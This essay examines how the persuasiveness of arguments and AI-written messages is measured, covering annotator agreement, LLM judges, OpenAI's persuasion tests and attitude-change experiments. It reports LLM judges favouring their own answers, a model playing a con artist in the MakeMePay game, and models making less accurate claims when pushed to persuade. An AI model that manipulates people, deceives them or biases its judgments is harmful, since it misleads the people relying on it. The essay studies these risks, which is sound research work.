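Developers might be able to make tone more informative. The method in *One Bias After Another* reduced the reward models' bias against hedging, and the resulting preference for hedged answers varied with the model's actual uncertainty. If that carried over to the language models trained on these rewards, readers would have more reason to pay attention to hedges.

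### More time, knowledge and evidence

People might also catch more errors if they had more time. The texts in Wen and colleagues' reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, probably more than 3,500 words. Most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read that much, and participants had three minutes. A longer limit should help with errors that a careful reading would expose, but Wen and colleagues didn't test one.

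Expertise probably helps too, as it did when experts and novices chose between explanations. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates whether a model had solved difficult maths and science problems correctly. People who saw only the solution judged it accurately 80% of the time when they said they already knew the answer, and 46.7% of the time when they said they couldn't solve the problem. The model was right half the time, so 46.7% is no better than guessing.

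The other participants saw some kind of explanation as well:

| Shown with the model's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

An argument for an answer made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers about as much but left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged. Arguments on both sides raised acceptance of right answers less but reduced acceptance of wrong ones the most, by about 7 points. This fits the earlier finding that people benefit more from a debate than from a single advisor. But each group had just 25 people, who each judged four right and four wrong answers, so a 7-point difference could easily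 be due to chance.

Sources are useful if people check them, but they often don't. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% said they checked a chatbot's answers some but not all of the time, and 14 people said they always did. In their experiment, displaying source icons didn't significantly change how accurate people thought an answer was, compared with the other formats.

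Researchers can also structure the annotation task more carefully, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. One simple option would be to ask about each sentence separately. An annotator would then have to judge the promise that no child will be run over again, instead of letting the true sentence before it make up for the false one.

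## Near-chance agreement and language models as judges

Asking about each sentence separately may help people find errors, but it can't make them prefer the same argument. When two arguments are both competent and make similar points, people may agree on the better one only slightly more often than they would by chance. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) reported such a case, in which two participants made the same choice 56.0% of the time. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model used as an LLM judge (a language model that makes the comparison in place of a person), matched the majority of participants on 72.0% of pairs. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that the model judged persuasiveness better than people did.

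### Fifty pairs of arguments about plastic

All the arguments supported a total ban on single-use plastics. Qwen3-30B, an open model, wrote each one in three steps. For every step, a second model chose one of ten subtopics, such as the failure of recycling, and one of ten structures, such as giving an example. If the subtopic was the success of existing bans and the structure was giving an example, Qwen had to continue a text that began "For example", and might describe California's ban. The finished argument was little more than the text from the three steps joined together.

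The researchers generated 5,000 arguments in this way. GPT-5-mini compared 50,000 random pairs of them, and a Bradley-Terry model turned those comparisons into a strength score for each argument. The researchers then picked 50 pairs for people to judge, some with similar scores and some with very different ones.

They recruited 310 Americans through Prolific and kept the 288 who passed two attention checks, which each paired a top-ranked argument with a deliberately spoiled one. Each participant chose the more persuasive argument in ten pairs, with no ties allowed. About 58 people judged each pair, and roughly half of them saw the arguments in the opposite order.

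| | All pairs | Small gap in GPT-5-mini's scores | Medium gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people agreed | 56.0% | 58.4% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| Alpha | 0.118 | 0.164 | 0.031 | 0.160 |
| Average share of people on the majority side | 65.2% | 67.2% | 59.3% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5-mini matched the majority | 72.0% | 70.6% | 70.6% | 75.0% |

People agreed no more often on pairs that GPT-5-mini had scored far apart than on pairs it had scored close together, so a large gap in its scores was a poor sign that readers would see a clear difference.

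Agreement was far lower than in the climate study, where kappa was 0.52. One likely reason is that the climate arguments came in very different styles, while the arguments here all drew on the same ten subtopics and were pieced together in the same way. On the medium-gap pairs, the average majority was 59.3%. If 58 people chose by coin toss, the majority would average about 55%, so some of these majority labels may be close to arbitrary.

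### Why 72% and 56% are not comparable

Suppose that in every pair, two thirds of readers prefer the same argument. Two readers drawn at random then agree (2/3)² + (1/3)² ≈ 56% of the time. A judge that always picks the more popular argument matches the majority 100% of the time but agrees with a random reader only 67% of the time. It is easier to match the majority than a single reader because the majority label leaves out the readers who disagreed.

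GPT-5-mini matched the majority on 36 of the 50 pairs (72.0%). A fairer comparison for this figure is how often a participant was on the majority side, which was 65.2%. That rate is slightly inflated because each person's own vote counted towards the majority. The two rates differ by the equivalent of three or four pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5-mini's rate is about 58% to 83%, so it may have been no better at matching the majority than a typical participant.

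One can also estimate how often GPT-5-mini agreed with individual participants. If the majority had been 65.2% on every pair, the answer would be

0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348 = 57%

The true figure is probably nearer 60%, because the model did better on pairs with larger majorities. That is only slightly above the 56% for two people.

Bamberger and colleagues compared 72.0% with 56.0%, but also ran a leave-one-out test, which treats people and the model more evenly. They removed one participant at a time and checked, for each pair that person had judged, whether the model's choice or the person's had more support among the remaining participants. The model's choice had at least as much support in 84.1% of these comparisons.

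The 84% figure counts draws in GPT-5-mini's favour, and the result was a draw whenever the model and the participant made the same choice, so it doesn't mean that the model beat 84% of people. A coin flip would lose only when it disagreed with a participant on the majority side, which would happen in 0.5 × 0.652 = 33% of cases. A second participant would disagree with the first 44% of the time and be on the minority side in half of those cases, so would lose 22% of the time.

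| Who replaces the removed participant | Score on the leave-one-out test |
|---|---|
| A coin | About 67% |
| Another participant | About 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.1% |
| A judge that always picks the majority's choice | 100% |

GPT-5-mini therefore did somewhat better than a typical participant would have. Its choices also had a correlation of 0.493 with the share of people who preferred each argument, which is good evidence that they contain information about readers' preferences. Some of that information may be about length, since length alone explained about 48% of the variation in GPT-5-mini's scores for the plastics arguments, and people often choose longer texts too.

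### Comparing speakers from different debates

The annotators in Robinson and colleagues' study of debates between students and language models also agreed little, but their comparison was harder. Each saw two four-turn excerpts from different debates and judged which excerpt's "Speaker A" had the more persuasive arguments. Both Speaker As argued from the same political side, so annotators couldn't simply pick the one who shared their politics. But the debates covered healthcare, immigration and welfare, and the two speakers could be answering different opponents.

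Each of 3,234 people made three comparisons. They could call the speakers equally persuasive, and they rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Alpha was 0.188 for the choices and 0.04 for the confidence ratings.

If some pairs were clearly harder than others, people should have felt unsure about the same ones, but their confidence ratings agreed barely more than expected by chance (alpha = 0.04). However, the researchers treated the five confidence levels as unordered categories, so "confident" and "very confident" counted as just as much of a disagreement as the two ends of the scale. An alpha that took the order into account would probably have been higher.

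### How much disagreement comes from ties

When annotators can call a tie, two of them can disagree without preferring opposite texts. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, 2026), six volunteers compared 120 pairs of model answers to general requests. The researchers dropped one volunteer who agreed less with the others, which would have raised the reported agreement a little. The remaining five had an alpha of 0.47 and called a tie 23% of the time. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side.

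From these figures, one can estimate what two of the annotators would do on 100 typical pairs:

| Outcome | Pairs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Both choose the same answer | 46 |
| Both call a tie | 9 |
| One calls a tie, the other chooses | 28 |
| They choose opposite answers | 17 |

Direct contradictions were therefore fairly uncommon. Casu and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.68 when both annotators picked a side, but this is probably higher than it would be if chance agreement were calculated for two options. For alpha, they recorded each choice as the name of the model that wrote the preferred answer. If they did the same for kappa, chance agreement among the six models would be about one in six, even though annotators chose between only two answers at a time. By the estimate above, annotators who both picked a side agreed 46 times out of 63, or 73%. With chance agreement at 50%, that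 gives a kappa of about 0.46.

Banning ties wouldn't necessarily have raised agreement. If everyone who called a tie had guessed instead, two annotators would have agreed on about 46 + 14 + 4.5 = 64.5 pairs out of 100, for a kappa of 0.29, about the same as with ties allowed and choices recorded as first answer, second answer or tie. Agreement would rise only if people who call a tie tend to lean the same way. In the plastics study, which had no tie option, some of the disagreement probably came from people who saw no real difference but had to choose.

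Casu and colleagues did not ask annotators why they called a tie, and they acknowledge that written reasons would have shown how each person distinguished a tie from a preference. One annotator might call a tie because two answers seem identical, and another because one answer is clearer and the other more complete.

### Noise or real differences between readers

Low agreement could mean that annotators made many mistakes or that they really preferred different arguments. If most disagreement comes from mistakes, one argument in each pair is better and annotators miss it because they are inattentive, misread or guess. It then makes sense to collect more votes, remove careless annotators and use the majority label.

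The judgments in the plastics study may be noisy. Participants averaged 13.5 minutes for 12 questions, or just over a minute per pair. The attention checks were easy, so passing them shows only that someone had read closely enough to recognise a spoiled argument.

The other view, perspectivism, holds that no single label is right for everyone, because readers differ in their knowledge, values and expectations of an argument. Perspectivists therefore keep every annotator's label, ideally with some information about the annotator. Researchers can then report how readers split, such as 65–35, or train a program to predict how different kinds of reader will judge. Suppose parents tend to prefer a plastics argument about health, while shop owners prefer one about costs. A majority label would hide this difference, and a campaign that relied on it might send shop owners the argument they like less.

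Keeping every label means keeping careless ones, and ten choices per person are too few to learn much about anyone's taste. The perspectivist view also suits judgments of persuasiveness better than judgments of accuracy, because a judgment of accuracy can be wrong.

Robinson and colleagues argue that their annotators had low agreement because persuasiveness is subjective, not because the judgments were noisy. They point out that rankings of the debaters were very similar across groups of annotators. Similarity to the overall ranking, where 1 means identical, was 0.990 for left-leaning annotators, 0.922 for right-leaning ones, 0.991 for women and 0.980 for men.

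These rankings can't settle the question, because random errors also average out when each debater has hundreds of judgments. The overall ranking also included the groups' own votes, about half of them from left-leaning annotators. If anything, the results are evidence against one simple form of perspectivism, because the groups' rankings should have differed more if politics or gender had caused much of the disagreement. People could still have differed in personal tastes that cut across these groups.

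A better test is to have the same people judge the same pairs twice. The share of disagreement that comes from stable differences between people is

(agreement with oneself − agreement with others) / (1 − agreement with others)

In the plastics study, participants agreed with each other 56% of the time. If they had also repeated their own choices only 56% of the time, all the disagreement would come from people wavering and none from stable differences between them. Stable differences would account for half the disagreement if participants had repeated 78% of their choices, and for all of it if they had never changed their minds.

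The second session should come late enough for people to have forgotten their answers, and it should reverse the order of each pair so that a habit of choosing the first text doesn't look like a stable preference. The IBM study of length-matched arguments had 500 pairs judged again months later, and the vote shares were fairly stable. That result doesn't show how consistent each person was, because vote shares can stay the same while many individuals switch in both directions. Even a consistent preference may not be thoughtful, since someone could choose the longer argument every time.

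### Language models as judges of argument quality

LLM judges are cheap and can compare far more pairs than people can. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested 12 open models on the 13,952 pairs of web arguments that Gienapp and colleagues collected. For each pair, a model judged which argument was stronger logically, rhetorically (how well it would persuade an audience) and dialectically (how well it would help resolve a disagreement). The model could answer A, B or tie, and they took the majority answer from three runs of each comparison. They also tried adding three solved examples from the same topic or a list of narrower qualities to the prompt.

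The best model was Llama 3.3 70B with examples. The table compares its average over the three questions with those of a weaker model and two simple baselines.

| | Matched the crowd worker's label | Published kappa | Correlation with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B with examples | 52.9% | 0.493 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 22B without examples | 42.9% | 0.381 | −0.09 |
| Always answering "A" | 46.9% | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.10 |
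| Answering at random | 35.8% | 0.286 | −0.02 |

The kappa of 0.493, which the researchers call moderate agreement, can't be on the usual scale, where answering at random or always answering "A" should give about 0. The raw figures allow a rough correction. Crowd workers chose A about 47% of the time, B about 40% and a tie about 13%. If Llama used the three labels in the same proportions, chance agreement would be 0.47² + 0.40² + 0.13², or about 40%, and its kappa would be (0.529 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or about 0.2.

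Llama's ranking of the arguments is better evidence of its ability than the number of human labels it matched. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.47 with the human one. Always answering "A" matched nearly as many labels as Llama did but produced a ranking almost unrelated to the human one. Mistral 22B's labels seemed to agree moderately with people's, but its ranking was useless because it chose B far too often.

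It's hard to know how much better any model could have done, because only one crowd worker had judged each pair. Llama's 52.9% would be close to the best that could be expected if two workers would have agreed on 55% of pairs, but poor if they would have agreed on 80%. The models are also well behind current ones, so the scores are a weak guide to what LLM judges can do now.

Llama's kappas for the three questions were almost identical (0.493, 0.493 and 0.494). The model may have judged all three qualities equally well, or just judged overall quality each time. A judge of overall quality would do reasonably well on all three questions because the crowd's scores for the three qualities were correlated.

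When given examples, Llama also gave the same answer in all three runs on every pair, which is surprising because the researchers used a setting that normally makes a model's output vary. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since several of the smallest models were just as consistent but matched fewer of the human labels.

Casu and colleagues measured people and models the same way, which the plastics study mostly did not. They compared each verdict with those of individual annotators and gave half credit when only one of the two was a tie. After correction for chance, the annotators scored 0.30 to 0.41 against one another and six LLM judges scored 0.21 to 0.32 against the annotators, which puts the best model at the low end of the human range.

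In the same study, the models changed their verdicts about 29% of the time when a fabricated citation was added to an answer, usually turning against that answer. When asked the same kinds of question again with no change, they switched about 9% of the time. Five of the six models also gave their own answers higher scores than the other models' ratings would predict. A model that judges its own arguments, as Llama 2 did in the climate study, may have the same bias.

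### Predicting whose view had changed

Chen and colleagues compared models' judgments with whether replies on Change My View had changed someone's view, rather than with people's picks of the more persuasive text. They used 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair responding to the same post. One reply in each pair had received a delta, the forum's mark for a changed view, and the other had not. The models judged each reply separately.

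GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, was wrong 41.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted too many replies, while GLM-4.7 rejected too many. When the researchers told Gemini to predict the poster's reaction rather than play the poster, it rejected too many replies instead. How open-minded a model appeared therefore depended heavily on the prompt.

People and models both tended to favour longer replies and replies with links. But when a reply used different vocabulary from the original post, people were more likely to change their view and models were less likely to. This suggests that the models undervalued new points, although different vocabulary is only a rough measure of novelty.

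The low scores partly reflect how hard the task is. Each delta records one person's reaction, which may depend on experiences that the post never mentions. A reply that persuaded the poster only after further discussion also counted as a failure. We can't tell how far the models fell short of human performance without testing how well other people could predict the same deltas.

The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters. Ocampo and colleagues found the same pattern, with the small model Qwen2.5 7B matching Llama's labels 71.6% of the time but people's labels only 49.6%. Agreement among several LLM judges is therefore weak evidence that people would agree with them.

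### What a judge validated on contested labels can do

The plastics study shows that GPT-5-mini can predict, better than chance and perhaps better than a typical participant, which of two arguments most participants will prefer. Bamberger and colleagues claim good alignment only for that topic and judge. They also used LLM judges for four other topics (GPT-5-mini for two, a Gemini model for one and a Claude model for one), but did not have people check those judgments.

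They then used GPT-5-mini's preferences to search for better plastics arguments. They identified the sequences of subtopics and structures that should score highest and generated new arguments from them. GPT-5-mini preferred these to randomly planned arguments of the same length 78.7% of the time. No people made this comparison. If the model agreed with individual readers about 60% of the time here too, readers would prefer the new arguments only

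0.787 × 0.60 + 0.213 × 0.40 = 56%

of the time. Even that may be optimistic, because the search looked for whatever GPT-5-mini liked, including anything that it liked and people didn't. The published confidence interval of 73.9% to 83.2% doesn't cover this risk. It reflects how much the result might vary with a different sample of arguments, not how far the judge's taste differs from readers'. Having GPT-5-mini make more comparisons would narrow the interval without bringing its preferences any closer to people's.

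Contested labels also make a judge's errors hard to interpret, because missing a 90–10 majority is a serious mistake, while matching a 51–49 majority is mostly luck. Researchers would learn more by having the judge estimate what share of readers will prefer each argument, then comparing its estimates with the actual vote shares. They could also report separate results for pairs on which readers had a clear preference.

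A judge that matched every majority would still repeat the majority's mistakes, like those that novices shared in the study of reasoning problems. It also would not necessarily pick the argument that changes more minds. Bamberger and colleagues distinguish readers' preference for a text from its effect on them, and propose measuring beliefs before and after people read the arguments.

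## Whether preferred messages change minds

AI companies have also used people's preferences between messages to judge how risky a persuasive model might be. OpenAI (2024) describes such a test in the system card, or published safety report, for o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. People saw two short political messages, imagined reading both on social media, and chose the one they found more persuasive. Before its safety training, o1 won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI called the two models comparable, with o1 slightly less persuasive.

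The two messages in a pair always took the same side and came from the same prompt. The prompts asked for a range of strategies, including sarcasm, disparagement and logical reasoning. After its safety training, o1 refused to write political messages of this kind, so there is no win rate for the version that OpenAI released.

### What a win rate of 47.1% leaves out

OpenAI does not report how many judgments the 47.1% came from, or how often people agreed with each other. With 1,000 independent judgments, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 44% to 50%, so the two models might be equally persuasive. By Lee's rule of thumb, it takes about 3,100 judgments to reliably detect a preference this close to 50%.

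A win rate reported without an agreement figure could describe very different results. Suppose ten people judge each of 100 pairs. If almost every pair splits about 5–5, readers either see little difference between the models or have different tastes. If o1 wins 47 pairs by 10–0 and loses the other 53 by 0–10, readers agree perfectly and each model is clearly better at some messages. An average over all the prompts could also hide that a model wins with logic and loses with sarcasm.

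A win rate also doesn't measure how much either message persuades. Two messages could each be preferred half the time whether both raise support for a policy by five points or neither changes anyone's mind.

### Separate ratings of forum replies

OpenAI's other human test for o1 used posts from the Reddit forum Change My View, such as one arguing that guests should take their shoes off by default. OpenAI collected persuasive human replies to such posts and had its models write their own. Evaluators saw a post with one reply, from either a person or a model, and rated how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. They made 3,000 ratings in total.

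OpenAI summarised the results as the chance that a random model reply was rated higher than a random human reply. This was roughly 80% to 90% for o1, GPT-4o and two other models. Evaluators didn't compare two replies directly, so the figure isn't a head-to-head win rate, and it depends on how strictly different evaluators use the scale. A direct comparison avoids this problem.

It also depends on how the analyst treats equal ratings, which are common on a five-point scale. Here are invented ratings for a model and for people:

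| Rating | Model replies | Human replies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 0% | 30% |

A random model reply is rated higher than a random human reply 71% of the time and the same 23% of the time. The model's win rate is 71%, or 82.5% if each tie counts as half a win.

The ratings test compares models with people, while the side-by-side test compares models with each other. Both measure how persuasive the evaluators thought the replies were. The evaluators judged replies to someone else's post, and OpenAI did not ask whether their own views had changed.

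### What happened to the tests

OpenAI still listed both human tests in its system card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. In the GPT-4.5 card, published in February 2025, it kept only two automated games. In MakeMePay, the model plays a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o. In MakeMeSay, it tries to make GPT-4o say a secret codeword without noticing.

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4.5 card that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion. It argued that real-world risk depends not only on persuasive writing but also on how people personalise messages, distribute them at scale and present them over time. Influence operations it had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence. This is a fair criticism of a test based on one pair of short messages. But the remaining games are even further from real-world persuasion in one respect, because no people take part.

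The MakeMePay results also show how much the choice of measure can matter. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of conversations, more than any other model. But it often asked for only $2 or $3 of the $100 available, and OpenAI's deep research system collected more money in total. Similarly, one message could win more comparisons than another but change opinions less.

### A correlation across people

Researchers who design health campaigns have studied perceived persuasiveness for years, because they often test messages on a small audience before paying to distribute them. In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. They concluded that these judgments are useful for choosing messages.

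The 0.41 includes a correction for measurement error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

For example, if both measures have a reliability of 0.8, an observed correlation of 0.33 becomes 0.33/0.8 = 0.41.

Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, objects that correlations like this one compare people, while a campaign designer needs to compare messages. The two can point in opposite directions. Suppose three people read each of the speed limit arguments, rate how persuasive it is from 1 to 10, and then report their support for the lower limit from 0 to 100:

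| | Ratings | Average rating | Support afterwards | Average support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument A | 8, 6, 4 | 6 | 75, 55, 35 | 55 |
| Argument B | 7, 5, 3 | 5 | 80, 60, 40 | 60 |

Across the six people, ratings and support have a correlation of 0.90, but A has the higher average rating and B has the higher average support. If the two groups started with the same views, B was the more effective argument, but choosing by ratings would have selected A.

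O'Keefe suggests that ratings may reflect the reader more than the message. A smoker who has already set a date to quit may find an anti-smoking advert persuasive, while a committed smoker finds it silly. Months later, the first smoker is more likely to have quit, even if the advert had no effect on either. Several studies fit this explanation. For example, smokers who already wanted to quit tended to rate anti-smoking adverts as more effective.

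Pairwise judgments avoid part of this problem. Someone who is ready to quit may like both adverts but has to choose one, so sympathy for the message affects the choice less than it affects a rating. The chosen advert may still be the less effective one, because people can be wrong about what will change their own or other people's minds.

### How often the higher-rated message worked better

O'Keefe's 2018 review covered 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both perceived and actual effectiveness. The message rated more effective was actually more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly different from chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' ratings and their effects was about −0.05.

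These results are discouraging, but they don't show that ratings are useless. If the 151 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 58% would run from about 50% to 66%. The average correlation is also uncertain, because a study with two messages can only produce a correlation of 1 or −1.

It is also worth asking how well ratings would do if the 0.41 did apply to messages. Suppose perceived and actual effectiveness both follow a normal distribution across messages, with correlation ρ. For two messages chosen at random, the chance that the higher-rated one is also the more effective one is

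1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

With ρ = 0.41, this is 0.5 + 0.4225/3.1416 = 63.4%. The table shows the result for other correlations.

| Correlation across messages | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 58% |
| 0.41 | 63% |
| 0.85 | 82% |
| 1 | 100% |

So even on this generous reading of the 0.41, choosing the higher-rated message would be wrong more than a third of the time. O'Keefe's 58% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25, but its confidence interval includes 63%, so the count can't rule out a correlation of 0.41 across messages.

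The size of the difference in ratings also matters. With a correlation of 0.41, the higher-rated message would be the better one about 74% of the time if the ratings were two standard deviations apart, but only 53% of the time if they were a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Ratings would therefore be more useful for screening out very weak messages than for choosing between two good ones.

Attitude change seems to predict behaviour much better than perceived persuasiveness predicts attitude change. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* describes another review by O'Keefe, of 317 studies that each compared two messages. The same message did better on both attitudes and behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons (82%), and on both intentions and behaviour in 102 of 109 (94%). These figures imply correlations of at least 0.85, by the same kind of calculation as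 in the table. The correlations may be too high if the same participants supplied both measures, because any chance difference between the groups would then affect both.

### Replies to O'Keefe

In replies to the 2018 review, Cappella argued that ratings are a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness, and Davis and Duke defended them by pointing to the success of real public health campaigns. That success is only indirect evidence, because a campaign can work without being better than the version its designers rejected.

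*Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* compared statistical models of survey data on messages that appeal to fear. Models in which judging a message effective leads to attitude change fit the data better than models of the reverse. This is some evidence that ratings aren't just a by-product of persuasion. But it doesn't answer O'Keefe's objection, since a judgment could influence each reader's attitude even if the average ratings didn't put the messages in the right order of persuasiveness.

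The most relevant evidence is a randomised trial by Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024), *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*. According to *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, adverts against vaping that people initially found more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. Random assignment should make people who are ready to change equally common in each group, but it can't rule out readiness as an explanation for differences among people who saw the same advert. A single trial also can't show how often ratings rank messages correctly on other topics. *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* still describes the question as under debate.

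### Most messages differ very little in their effects

Choosing the better message is hard partly because the real differences in persuasiveness are usually small. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 30 choices a writer might face, such as whether to tell a story or how much evidence to give. The data came from 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants.

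The average difference in persuasiveness between the two versions, expressed as a correlation, had a median of about 0.10 across the choices. That is equivalent to three points on a scale like that of IQ tests, which have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Two messages that differ this little can both be very effective.

They also calculated a 95% prediction interval for each choice, the range where the result of a new study would probably fall. A confidence interval, by contrast, shows how precisely we know the average. An average can be clearly positive even though many individual studies find the opposite.

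| Choice | Average difference | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided instead of one-sided | 0.00 | −0.28 to 0.27 |
| Statistics instead of a story as evidence | 0.04 | −0.31 to 0.39 |
| Story instead of another format | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Vivid instead of plain | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| Strong instead of weak arguments | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| More instead of less evidence | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |

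For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included both positive and negative values. A vivid message, for example, is better on average, but a plain one could easily do better in the next study. The results were not much more consistent when O'Keefe and Hoeken looked at particular audiences or kinds of message.

More evidence was one of only two choices with an entirely positive interval. The other was a sales technique in which the seller says something confusing before giving a reason to buy. The result for evidence fits earlier findings that people often praised web debate arguments for their details and facts, and preferred factual climate arguments. On this point at least, what people say they find persuasive matches what tends to change attitudes.

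Studies of messages are usually too small to detect such differences. A study needs about 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10, but the median study in the review had 161, which gives it about a 25% chance.

Small studies also make it harder to test whether ratings work, because they can get the order of two messages wrong. If the true difference is 0.05, a study with 161 participants will favour the better message only about 74% of the time. Suppose ratings pick the truly better message in 65% of pairs. The ratings and the study would then agree in

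0.65 × 0.74 + 0.35 × 0.26 = 57%

of pairs. If many of the studies in O'Keefe's 2018 review had this problem, the 58% understates how often ratings were right.

People comparing two texts side by side can also notice differences that have almost no effect on their views. Suppose one speed limit argument raises support by six points on a 100-point scale and another raises it by seven. Readers might prefer the second by a wide margin because it is better written. But if people's support has a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment would need about 9,800 readers per argument to have an 80% chance of detecting the one-point difference.

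Asking people for their views before they read can reduce that number considerably. If answers before and after reading have a correlation of 0.8, the first answers account for most of the differences between people in the second, and about 3,500 readers per argument would be enough.

### Measuring attitude change directly

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether conversations with language models change people's political views. Their three experiments included 76,977 British adults and covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared their final answers with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

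The control group matters because people may change their answers for reasons other than the conversations, such as having had more time to think. If agreement averaged 58 after the conversations and 50 in the control group, the effect would be 8 percentage points, measured without anyone having to judge whether the model was persuasive.

This design measures the size of an effect, which a win rate doesn't. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok-3. The researchers also compared formats and found that a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, while a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. OpenAI's side-by-side test covered only short messages, so it would have missed any persuasiveness a model gains from responding to its audience.

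Participants might report a change just to please the researchers, or change their minds only briefly. In a follow-up one month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims made by the models. A language model with web search rated each claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of claims. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% of the claims did.

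Accuracy fell when they told the most persuasive models to focus on facts and evidence, the instruction that changed opinions the most:

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Other ways of making a model more persuasive also came with less accurate claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. For a combination of model, instructions and training chosen to be as persuasive as possible, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with averages of 9.4 points and 16% across all conditions.

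False claims don't seem to have been what made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but not significantly more persuasive. The false claims more likely arose because a model that produces many facts runs out of ones it can state reliably. One form of extra training made models more accurate with no detectable change in persuasiveness, so accuracy and persuasiveness don't always trade off.

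A preference test would have shown none of this unless someone had also checked the claims. People often miss errors in model answers, and they prefer assertive answers, so a confident but inaccurate message could be more likely to win.

Experiments of this kind need far more people than a preference test does, and they can't show which individuals a message persuaded, since nobody knows what each person would have answered without seeing it. Ethical limits on testing deception or fraud on real people are one reason researchers use simulated people instead.

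### Nine automated tests disagree

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie compared nine automated tests of persuasion by running them all on the same 15 models (*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, October 2026). Two of the tests were OpenAI's games. Two others came from studies covered earlier. One used Elaraby and colleagues' justifications, with GPT-4o as the judge, and the other used Pauli and colleagues' rewritten texts, scored by a program trained on people's judgments of persuasive language. In most of the remaining tests, GPT-4.1-mini played the person the model had to persuade.

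Each of the nine tests produced a ranking of the models, and seven different models came first on at least one test. The average correlation between two rankings was only 0.25. That average excludes a debate in which the model defended a wrong answer, because the results of that test were not reliable enough. The table shows how closely each of the eight reliable tests matched the average ranking from the other tests and the models' general ability on two standard benchmarks.

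| What the model had to do | Correlation with the other tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Justify a choice between two arguments | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Persuade someone to eat less meat | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Win support for a claim about a social or political issue | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Rewrite a text to be more persuasive | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Make someone say a codeword (MakeMeSay) | 0.52 | 0.58 |
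| Talk someone into a harmless request | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Get money from someone (MakeMePay) | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Convince someone of a false claim | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Random variation can't explain much of the disagreement. When the researchers split each test's items in half, the two halves ranked the models similarly, with correlations of 0.82 or higher for these eight tests. Correcting for measurement error, with the same formula as for the 0.41, raised the average correlation only from 0.25 to 0.29.

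Refusals were one cause. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored refused attempts as zero, so a model could rank low because it declined the task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, for example, refused every game of MakeMeSay. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average correlation to 0.34.

Some models also declined less directly. When told to argue for a false claim, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model, so its low score on this test came from unwillingness to mislead, not lack of skill. OpenAI avoided this confusion in its side-by-side test by using a version of o1 from before its safety training. If OpenAI had tested the released version and counted refusals as losses, o1's win rate would have been close to zero.

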